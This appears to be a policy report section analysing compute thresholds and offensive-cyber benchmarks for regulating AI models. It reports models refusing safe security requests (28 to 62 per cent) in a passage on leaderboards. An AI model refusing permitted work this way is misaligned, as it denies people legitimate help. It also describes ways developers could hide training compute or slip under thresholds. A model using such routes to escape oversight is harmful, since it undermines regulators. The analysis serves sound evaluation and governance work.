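*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the most suitable measure for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on other tasks, and more capable models can do more harm.

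Compute is therefore linked to risk through three imperfect correlations. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be about 0.51 (0.8^3), and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy".

Supporters of a compute threshold argue that a developer can estimate compute while planning a large training run, before there is a model to test on benchmarks. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can then require the developer to protect the parameters from theft during training. Early notice matters for cyber risk because a model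 can do damage before release, as the breach at Hugging Face showed.

Training also costs more as compute increases. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. A high threshold would therefore not affect most universities and small companies.

They argue that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, but that reducing training compute would usually make the model worse if the design and training method stayed the same. A developer staying under a compute threshold would therefore have to give up some of the ability that concerned the regulator.

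An inspector can check a reported figure by calculating it in both ways described above, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model reports 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but its cloud provider billed it for 7 million H100-hours. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, those hours would amount to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Either the chips ran at about 25 per cent of their peak, which is possible, or the developer trained something it has not declared.

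This check is easy if the cloud provider hands over its records. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise the work. Chips with built-in, tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. For now, an honest developer can easily report its compute, but one determined to cheat could probably hide some of it.

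### Hooker's objections

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, questioning whether a rule should depend on the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, takes a position close to the second. She points out that neither the EU nor the US justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. To do so, officials would need to know at what level of compute a particular danger appears, which she argues researchers have a poor record of predicting.

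Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 easily beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. On a public leaderboard of open-weight models, the average of the best daily scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. These comparisons are stronger evidence against parameter count than against compute, because a developer can train a small model for much longer. They still show how much developers can gain from better data and training methods at a fixed size.

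Hooker's example from biology is more relevant to cyber rules. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the threshold by a factor of six but did not appear to pose a distinctly new risk. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. A special threshold for hacking models would have the same weakness, since a developer could mix exploit code with enough ordinary text to stay outside the definition. Hooker adds that code models typically need less compute than other language models, so a single threshold for all models may be too high for code models.

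Heim and Koessler reply that she misunderstands what a threshold is for. They want regulators to use compute only to select models for testing, and to base safeguards on the test results. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer spends some time and money on tests and can then drop any precautions that prove unnecessary.

Using a compute threshold to select models for testing is a good answer to the objection that some harmless models exceed it. It is a weaker answer to the objection that some dangerous models fall below it, because a model the threshold misses may never be tested. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 5 of them dangerous, and the threshold selects 20 for testing, including 4 of the dangerous ones. This avoids 180 rounds of tests, but the fifth dangerous model is released untested. The European Commission can partly address this by designating models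 below the threshold, but somebody has to notice them first.

Hooker would replace a fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in an index. Heim and Koessler also favour updating thresholds and adding other measures. They disagree with Hooker mainly about whether compute is good enough to use as the first measure.

### Four loopholes

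Pistillo and Villalobos accept that compute thresholds will remain in law and look for ways that developers could get around them.

A developer might stop training just below the threshold and call the rest fine-tuning. Regulators can't sensibly treat all fine-tuning as retraining, because it usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute and thousands of people do it. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute.

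They derive the 15 per cent from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so it must fall by about 2 per cent to show with confidence that the model has improved. Cutting loss by 2 per cent takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

This derivation concerns text prediction in general, and much less fine-tuning could improve a narrow skill. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of Google's Minerva, which improved at mathematics through fine-tuning that took less than 10 per cent of its training compute. A regulator worried about hacking therefore could not safely assume that fine-tuning below 15 per cent is harmless.

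Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing a trained model can cut the required compute by a factor of about 10. They describe an "incognito" model, which a developer trains above the threshold but never sells, and uses only to teach a smaller model that stays below it. They suggest covering the smaller model whenever the larger one was above the threshold, or using a threshold 10 times lower for models made this way.

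The European Commission's guidelines came out five months later and adopted neither idea. Suppose the hidden parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has 100 billion active parameters. It generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller model, which takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. If training the smaller model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer reports a total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which excludes the compute used to train the parent and is below the threshold.

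A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parameters and continuing to train it. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train a model of the new size from scratch. The EU's cumulative rule counts both stages of training, but the saving still lets a more capable model fit below the threshold.

The last loophole is to use more compute when the model is running, for example by having it write many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that this method can replace up to a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, but only with 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per request.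 These estimates are rough because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure this tradeoff.

Running a model this way makes every request more expensive, which Pistillo and Villalobos think may discourage developers from relying on it. Their argument is fairly convincing for a chatbot with millions of customers, but weaker for hacking, where an attacker may need only one success and can spend heavily on it.

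Heim and Koessler, who defend the thresholds, also recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually made up about 1 per cent of the total and that repeating the calculation for every new version would be impractical. They acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more pre-training compute, but thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth. Regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about 10 times lower.

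A year later, Erben, Heim and two colleagues reported that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of its compute for R1 on post-training. They wrote that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. They recommend counting all the compute that directly changes a deployed model's parameters, including post-training. This is a substantial change from the 2024 proposal, and it suggests that pre-training compute alone is now too narrow a measure even for a filter.

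### From general ability to hacking

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defends compute thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. OpenAI's next releases weakened that pattern. The research institute Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had focused more on post-training a smaller model.

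A ranking by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5, its more capable successor. A rule that called for a new review whenever a developer's training compute rose would not have triggered one for GPT-5. Both models could still exceed a fixed threshold, so the example counts mainly against using compute to compare models. It also counts somewhat against the scaling argument, because both models came from the same company within half a year.

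Reinforcement learning may widen this gap for hacking in particular. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, so a developer can let a model attempt thousands of attacks and reward the successful ones without paying experts to mark them. Two models with identical pre-training could then differ greatly in offensive skill. If post-training is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 5 to 20, a post-trained model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training could match a model with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and no such post-training.

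A developer can also improve a model's hacking ability without using more training tokens, by replacing less useful text with vulnerability reports, program code and worked exploits. The compute formula gives the same result after this change because it counts tokens regardless of their content.

Training compute also excludes the compute an attacker uses to run the model. Suppose an attacker runs the mixture-of-experts model from the earlier example with 100 million tokens, the budget AISI uses, for each attempt to attack a network. At two operations per active parameter per token, one attempt takes about 10^19 FLOP, ignoring some extra computation for long texts. A thousand attempts would take about 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train the model. Larger token budgets can raise hacking scores considerably, but they would hardly change the total even if a regulator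 counted run-time compute.

The published evidence for compute thresholds mostly concerns abilities broader than cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws for text prediction. Erben and colleagues report that, after post-training, compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. A cybersecurity bar depends on a small group of related tasks, so averaging probably helps it less than it helps a rule about general ability.

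A direct test would be to plot many models' hacking scores against the logarithm of their training compute and measure the scatter around the trend. The scatter matters more to a regulator than the slope. If models typically differed from the trend by the equivalent of a fivefold change in compute, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could hack as well as a typical model trained with anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders would struggle to run this test on the models of most interest, because the leading closed models of 2026 lack public estimates of training compute.

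### How a fixed threshold ages

Better model designs, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

| Yearly improvement | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
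| 3 times | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold in a little over two years. If it improves sixfold, this takes about 15 months. California's threshold starts to miss new models with the capability almost immediately, because it equals the compute needed today.

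The rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14). That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3), so the sixfold row is slightly more pessimistic than their fastest estimate. They studied models released up to 2023 and did not measure hacking. Progress on exploits could easily be faster or slower, particularly now that developers put more of their effort into post-training.

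Efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but training runs are also growing, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues found that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. An agency with enough staff to test only 20 models a year would need another way to choose among them.

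Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the workload manageable, but whether a model is covered would then depend on how much compute other developers use. For example, if the largest run is 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 is above it. If the largest run is four times bigger a year later, the threshold rises to 8 × 10^25. A new model identical to the old one would then escape review, although it could break into the same networks.

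## Choosing benchmarks that still tell models apart

Anyone applying a capability bar eventually has to test the model, because parameter counts and compute figures don't show whether it can break into a network. The available benchmarks measure very different things, from answering multiple-choice questions to attacking a real phone. Scores on the older ones have risen so fast that several can barely separate the leading models.

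### Exams and staged exercises

Knowledge exams are the cheapest tests to run. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) uses questions from websites where people share material from professional certification exams. A model got credit only if it chose all the correct options and no others. Leading models came close to full marks on two older quizzes about general security and reached the usual professional pass mark of about 80 per cent on Cisco's networking exams. They did worse on specialised material. The best score on configuring Fortinet's security products was 62.4 per cent, and only one model passed the questions on a formal standard for industrial control systems.

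A high score on an exam shows that a model knows the facts and vocabulary of security, but not that it can use them. A model might define a buffer overflow correctly without being able to find one. None of the companies' written bars concerns knowledge alone, so an exam is at most a quick first check.

Capture-the-flag tasks test practical skill. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, where the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness, for instance in a file that only an administrator may read. The model runs commands until it recovers the flag or runs out of attempts. Cybench, the best-known public set, has 40 of these tasks, taken from hacking competitions.

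Solving one shows that a model can carry out a short attack by itself. But the tester has already chosen the target. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that a real attacker has to find a vulnerable machine among secure ones and get past active defences.

Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, keeps a private set of tests called Atomic Tasks. Each covers one skill, such as analysing a compiled program or breaking unusual encryption. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular's paper, reports that leading models solved almost none of the hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent of them by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise partly to better harnesses, so the models themselves may have improved less than the scores did.

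### Reproducing flaws and building exploits

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects. In the standard task, the model gets a description of a flaw and the unpatched source code, and must write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. The testers run this input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory. The model succeeds if only the unpatched version crashes.

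Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. The model may have to trace a path through thousands of files to reach the faulty line, but it does not have to discover the flaw, because the description it receives often includes the flaw's type and approximate location. CyberGym also has a harder level without the description and easier levels that add the location of the crash or the patch itself, so a score means little unless the developer states the level.

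*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers more of the process, because the model must find the flaw, prove that it exists and write a patch. The benchmark includes 920 flaws in 139 projects, and the median project has about 613,000 lines of code.

A model that can find a flaw and prove it exists may still be unable to exploit it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap. Security experts graded proofs of concept from 1 (only triggers the bug) to 4 (achieves the attacker's goal), and models then tried to build exploits with and without these proofs. With level 4 proofs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built 26 of 27 exploits, compared with 15 without them. Neither of the two models tested built an exploit for any of nine flaws with level 1 proofs, although some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit.

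Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measure how far a model gets along this route. They use 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with the browser engine's normal defences switched on. The model gets the patch and a short description, then has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool call. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers:

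1. reaching the flawed code
2. triggering the flaw
3. controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region
4. reading and writing memory outside the sandbox
5. taking control of the program and running the attacker's code.

The grading software checks most of these directly, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success. For example, to test whether a model can read memory it should not be able to reach, the software puts a random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it.

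The eight public models in the study commonly caused crashes, but only one of them escaped the sandbox, and it did so on a single flaw. Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. A benchmark that counted only crashes would have hidden most of that difference.

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 898 flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. In its standard test, the model starts with a working proof of concept and has two hours to attack a target with several defences switched off (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). Both exploit benchmarks start from a known flaw and end once the model has broken into one system, so neither tests whether the model could find the flaw itself or move on through a network.

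### Ranges and real systems

A cyber range is a simulated network, such as AISI's corporate network, in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Irregular's version, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to survey the target, find flaws, build exploits and continue the attack after breaking in. Success shows that the model can keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. In late 2025, Irregular found that models often chose sensible individual commands but lost track of the network or kept following a plan that had failed. A range still leaves out some of the difficulty of a real attack, because its builders ensure that a route through the network exists and often include no defenders.

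Irregular's *FrontierCyber* replaces the simulated network with real phones, routers, databases and online services. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the model's starting position. In one, the model controls a phone app with no special permissions and must copy a file from the Downloads folder. In another, the model can only send the phone a text message. One model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

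Solving a challenge is strong evidence of offensive capability, since the model has found and used a route into a real system. A failure is harder to interpret because there may be no usable flaw to find. Irregular therefore estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance, from factors such as the system's defences and how thoroughly researchers have already examined it, and revises the estimate after seeing how models perform. It also gives credit for partial progress. For example, its staff install an app with a distinctive name on a phone. If the model mentions that name while attacking through the browser, it has probably reached information the browser should have protected.

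FrontierCyber's difficulty changes as manufacturers repair flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular warns that a run in June can't be compared with another model's run in September, even on the same version of the benchmark. This makes FrontierCyber better suited to comparing models tested at the same time than to enforcing a fixed pass mark over several years. Irregular reports that models solved some challenges and found previously unknown flaws, but it gives no scores in its announcement.

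### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The table compares an early leading score on each benchmark with the latest one reported. Irregular gives both Cybench scores, though developers obtained some scores on only part of the set. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives the latest figures for CyberGym, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym, all for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder gives the early ExploitBench score, and LLM Stats lists the later one, a self-reported score for Claude Fable 5. Doroshenko gives the CyScenarioBench score in a newsletter.

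| Benchmark | Tasks | Early leading score | Latest leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 10% (early 2024) | 82% (November 2025) |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 22% (2025) | 85.6% (2026) |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 62% of capabilities (May 2026) | 78% (2026) |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | – | 69.8% (2026) |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 17.5% (May 2026) | 39.5% (2026) |
| CyScenarioBench | Private | – | 36.7% (June 2026) |

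These scores are not all comparable over time, because developers use different harnesses and limits. For example, the early ExploitGym score comes from the two-hour test, but OpenAI may have allowed more time.

A benchmark can hide differences between models when their scores are close to the maximum. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent, so the specialised model solved about 5 per cent more tasks. On ExploitGym they scored 39.5 and 25.95 per cent, so it solved about 50 per cent more. An official who saw only the CyberGym results might dismiss the new model as a minor update. However, the two benchmarks test different skills, so the larger gain on ExploitGym may simply mean that OpenAI improved exploit-building more than bug reproduction.

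Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. They found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure it, so they asked it to find and exploit new flaws instead. That gave strong evidence of what the model could do but no score to compare with other models' scores. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-driven attack testing, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that public benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. The low scores on ExploitGym suggest that this is no longer true of every public benchmark.

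Irregular argues that older, saturated benchmarks are still useful for some purposes, such as confirming that a model has reached a given level, detecting that a new version has become worse, or comparing smaller models. For example, if an agency sets its bar at 80 per cent on a suite and two models score 95 and 97 per cent, both are clearly above the bar, even though the suite can't show which is better.

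This is a good defence when the bar lies within the suite's range of difficulty. It does not help with a bar such as OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a model to find and exploit new flaws in many hardened systems. A perfect score on Cybench would not show whether a model can do this, because none of the benchmark's tasks is that hard.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's tasks or solutions. Benchmarks built from past flaws are especially prone to it, since the bug report, the patch and sometimes a working exploit are already on the internet. A model may succeed partly by remembering the answer. It still has to adapt that answer to the test system, which is a useful skill for an attacker, but the score no longer measures how well the model would handle an unfamiliar flaw.

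Cybench's makers chose competition tasks from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the risk of contamination, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026). That helped with models trained before competitors published their solutions, but it helps little with models trained in 2026. Irregular notes that correcting for contamination has already lowered some older models' Cybench scores.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared results on older CyberGym flaws with results on 139 newer ones and found no strong effect from contamination. But every flaw in the set was public by 21 April of that year, so their finding can't be extended to models trained on more recent text.

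One solution is to use only flaws that became public after the models' training data ends. Cheng and colleagues did this with 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The test was uncontaminated by training data but very small, and developers may train their next models on the same attacks. Private tasks, such as Irregular's, stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

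Lee and Brumley give every model the patch, which reduces the advantage of remembering it. A model could still remember a published exploit, but for at least one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview did more than repeat what was public. The known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same approach but dismissed it as too complex.

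### Faulty tasks and scoring

CVE-Bench, a set of 40 flaws in web applications, originally had a grader that could give credit for failed attacks. One way to test an attack on a database is to insert a SLEEP command, which makes the database pause, and check whether the website responds more slowly. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that the original grader looked only for the command in the database's logs, where it could appear even if the attack had failed. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected the scoring.

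Scoring can also be too harsh. If a developer's patch repaired only part of a flaw, a correct proof of concept will crash both the old and the new version, and CyberGym will count it as a failure. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete patches and updated the affected tasks. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audited the materials for all 1,507 tasks. But it used a single run of one model and did not rerun the model on corrected tasks, so the effect on scores is unknown.

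Some CyberGym tasks may also have inadequate descriptions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to filter out such tasks, and a human check of 300 cases found that the filter had a precision of 96 per cent. If the other 4 per cent had poor descriptions and the same rate held across the benchmark, about 60 tasks would be affected. Those tasks hardly mattered when the best models failed about 1,200. A model that scores 85.6 per cent fails only about 217, so poor descriptions could account for a substantial share of its failures.

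Even a consistent scoring rule can measure the wrong thing. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in ExploitGym, but 69 did not count towards its main score because the model had used a different flaw from the intended one. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure skill at exploiting a particular bug. For a capability bar, the full 226 is probably more relevant, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

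Some leaderboards may mostly reflect a model's willingness to help. Vals AI puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 41.07 per cent on its cyber leaderboard, below the small open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B, at 67.80 per cent. Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain its low score. Refusals are a more plausible explanation. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models and found that five refused every risky request and between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones.

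### False alarms

A test that only counts flaws found rewards a model for reporting flaws everywhere. Fort's first FreeBSD test had this weakness. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 pieces of code and asked whether each was vulnerable. The published rates imply that 78 were vulnerable and 72 were sound. The table compares the researchers' own security model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a hypothetical program that always answers "vulnerable".

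| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "vulnerable" | 78 | 72 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 70% |
| Researchers' own model | 66 | 7 | 90% |

Ranking by flaws found would put the imaginary program first, while ranking by correct warnings would reverse the order. Dahiya and colleagues have an obvious interest in the second ranking, but publishing both rates lets readers judge the tradeoff.

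False alarms take up a defender's staff time. An attacker can have the model try to exploit each suspected flaw and discard those it can't exploit, which uses tokens rather than staff time. A benchmark for an offensive capability bar is therefore better if it requires a working proof or exploit, as CyberGym and ExploitBench do, though neither penalises failed attempts.

### Narrow coverage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and compared the available tests with the stages of real attacks. They found that testers concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook reconnaissance (learning about the target), evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access after breaking in). Models showed significant potential at all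 three.

In many of the recorded attempts, attackers used AI for tasks other than finding new flaws, such as researching an organisation's staff, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails, adding encryption to malicious software and searching stolen files. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is that AI reduces the time or expertise needed for some stages of an attack. A model could therefore make attacks much easier without scoring higher on any exploit benchmark.

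CyberGym is also narrow because it covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by citing industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that such errors make up more than 70 per cent of high-severity vulnerabilities. Websites, however, tend to have different weaknesses, such as letting one customer open another's account. When Dahiya and colleagues tested general-purpose models on five web applications with 118 known flaws, the models found only 4 to 8 per cent of them, or 10 to 19 per cent with extra security tools. Refusals by GPT-5.4 probably lowered some of these scores, but a high CyberGym score still can't replace a test on websites.

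Newer suites fill some of the gaps. FrontierCyber includes challenges in which the model must keep its access after a phone restarts. Irregular says it could also add alerts and monitoring for the model to avoid, which would begin to test evasion.

### A checklist, applied to Beam

Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. By the formula in the previous section, pre-training it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Including its large reinforcement-learning run would raise the total. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's offensive cyber risk as "Limited".

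Reflection based this rating partly on 50 private challenges from Irregular: 40 Atomic Tasks and 10 from CyScenarioBench. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands in each challenge. The table applies seven questions that an evaluator should ask about any suite.

| Question | Answer for Beam |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks match the bar? | Partly. Reflection is concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure, but the challenges take place in isolated test systems. |
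| Can the suite still separate the models? | Yes, but mainly through its harder tasks. Most models solved nearly all 14 easy challenges and between one and six of the 14 hard ones. |
| Could the model have seen the answers? | Probably not, since Irregular keeps the challenges private. |
| Is the scoring sound? | The platform checks for an exact flag, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. |
| Can false alarms raise the score? | No. Only a recovered flag counts. |
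| Which parts of an attack are missing? | Persistence, large-scale discovery of new flaws, and attacks on hardened real systems. |
| Are the comparison models suitable? | Yes for comparing Beam with other open-weight models, but not for placing it against the closed frontier. |

This suite is reasonable for the comparison Reflection wanted to make. The two best models solved 31 challenges. Beam solved 9 of the easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the only expert one. It also solved the second-highest number of hard ones, so its total can't be much above 26.

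Beam's results are odd, however, because it did worse than most models on the easy challenges and better than most on the hard ones. With so few challenges this may be chance, but something other than a lack of skill could also have stopped Beam on the easy ones. Reflection used a general-purpose harness that it had not adapted for hacking, and it had trained the model to refuse some cyber requests. An evaluator should read the transcripts of the five easy failures before treating the score as the limit of Beam's ability.

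Reflection defines "Limited" as not materially expanding the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The results give some support to that claim, but they can't show whether Beam falls below a fixed bar such as Amazon's. That bar concerns discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities, which the suite does not test on real software. Reflection acknowledges that a stronger harness would probably raise Beam's score, and anyone who downloads the model can build one.

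## Running the tests: tools, budget and safeguards

Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model and get very different scores, because each has to choose a harness, a token budget (how much text the model may read and write in one attempt at a task), a number of attempts, and whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a testing guide from the think tank CSIS, adds the skill of the person using the model. Any of these factors can move a model's score across a capability bar.

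### What the harness contributes

A good harness manages the model's memory as well as running its commands. Some leading models can take in only 200,000 tokens at once, while an attack on a network can use tens of millions. The harness used in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passes 130,000 tokens. Without such summaries, a model could reach its token limit partway through an attack, and the tester would record a failure that a different harness would have avoided.

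A harness can also do part of the hacking. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues tried to measure how much in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type, including buffer overflows and a hard-coded password. They also added harmless code that looks dangerous, to catch tools that only search for suspicious function names. They used LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that runs on a laptop.

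The full pipeline ran seven copies of the model, with different roles, for three rounds. In the first stage, the copies and a set of handwritten pattern searches examined the source code, and another handwritten component sorted the findings into standard types of weakness. In the second stage, the pipeline ran the program on handcrafted inputs and the model's variations on them, while a sanitizer checked for memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

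The researchers then ran the seven copies on the same program without the handcrafted inputs, the pattern searches or the sorting, so the model had to write its own test inputs. None of these inputs triggered a planted flaw, and the model scored 0 of 9 on the crash measure. Some inputs contained placeholder text or commands cut off halfway. When the researchers gave credit for pointing to a faulty line, the model scored 2 of 9, and it named the type of weakness correctly for only one of those.

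The results for the full pipeline look even worse for the model. Handwritten patterns and handcrafted inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and handwritten searches for the other two. The model got credit for one flaw, the hard-coded password, which a search had already found. A conventional program with no language model would probably have found most of the nine.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, the harness and the test protocol together. They cite research on AgentFlow, which redesigns harnesses automatically, as independent support. The same model passed between 20 and 80 per cent of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in.

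The pipeline's perfect score means little by itself, because the researchers developed it through five versions against the same nine flaws and so in effect fitted it to the answers. An early version read the names of the flaws from comments in the code. The gap between the two configurations is more informative, because once the handcrafted parts were switched off, their tuning could not help the model. But the gap comes from one small program and one very weak model, whose results varied so much that the same set-up could point to four flaws in one run and none in another. The study also did not vary the size of the model, so we can't conclude from it that harnesses matter more than models.

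Tests on real systems avoid the problem of planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. This gap suggests that the choice of model still greatly affects the score.

The study suggests a way to test claims, such as AISLE's, that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. A tester can rerun the harness with a much weaker model, or with none, and see how much the score drops.

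### The token budget

Larger token budgets raise hacking scores, and the gains continue at higher budgets than testers used to assume. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

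AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the bar were 25 per cent, the model would reach it at about 26 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would measure about 17.5 per cent and wrongly report that the model was well below the bar.

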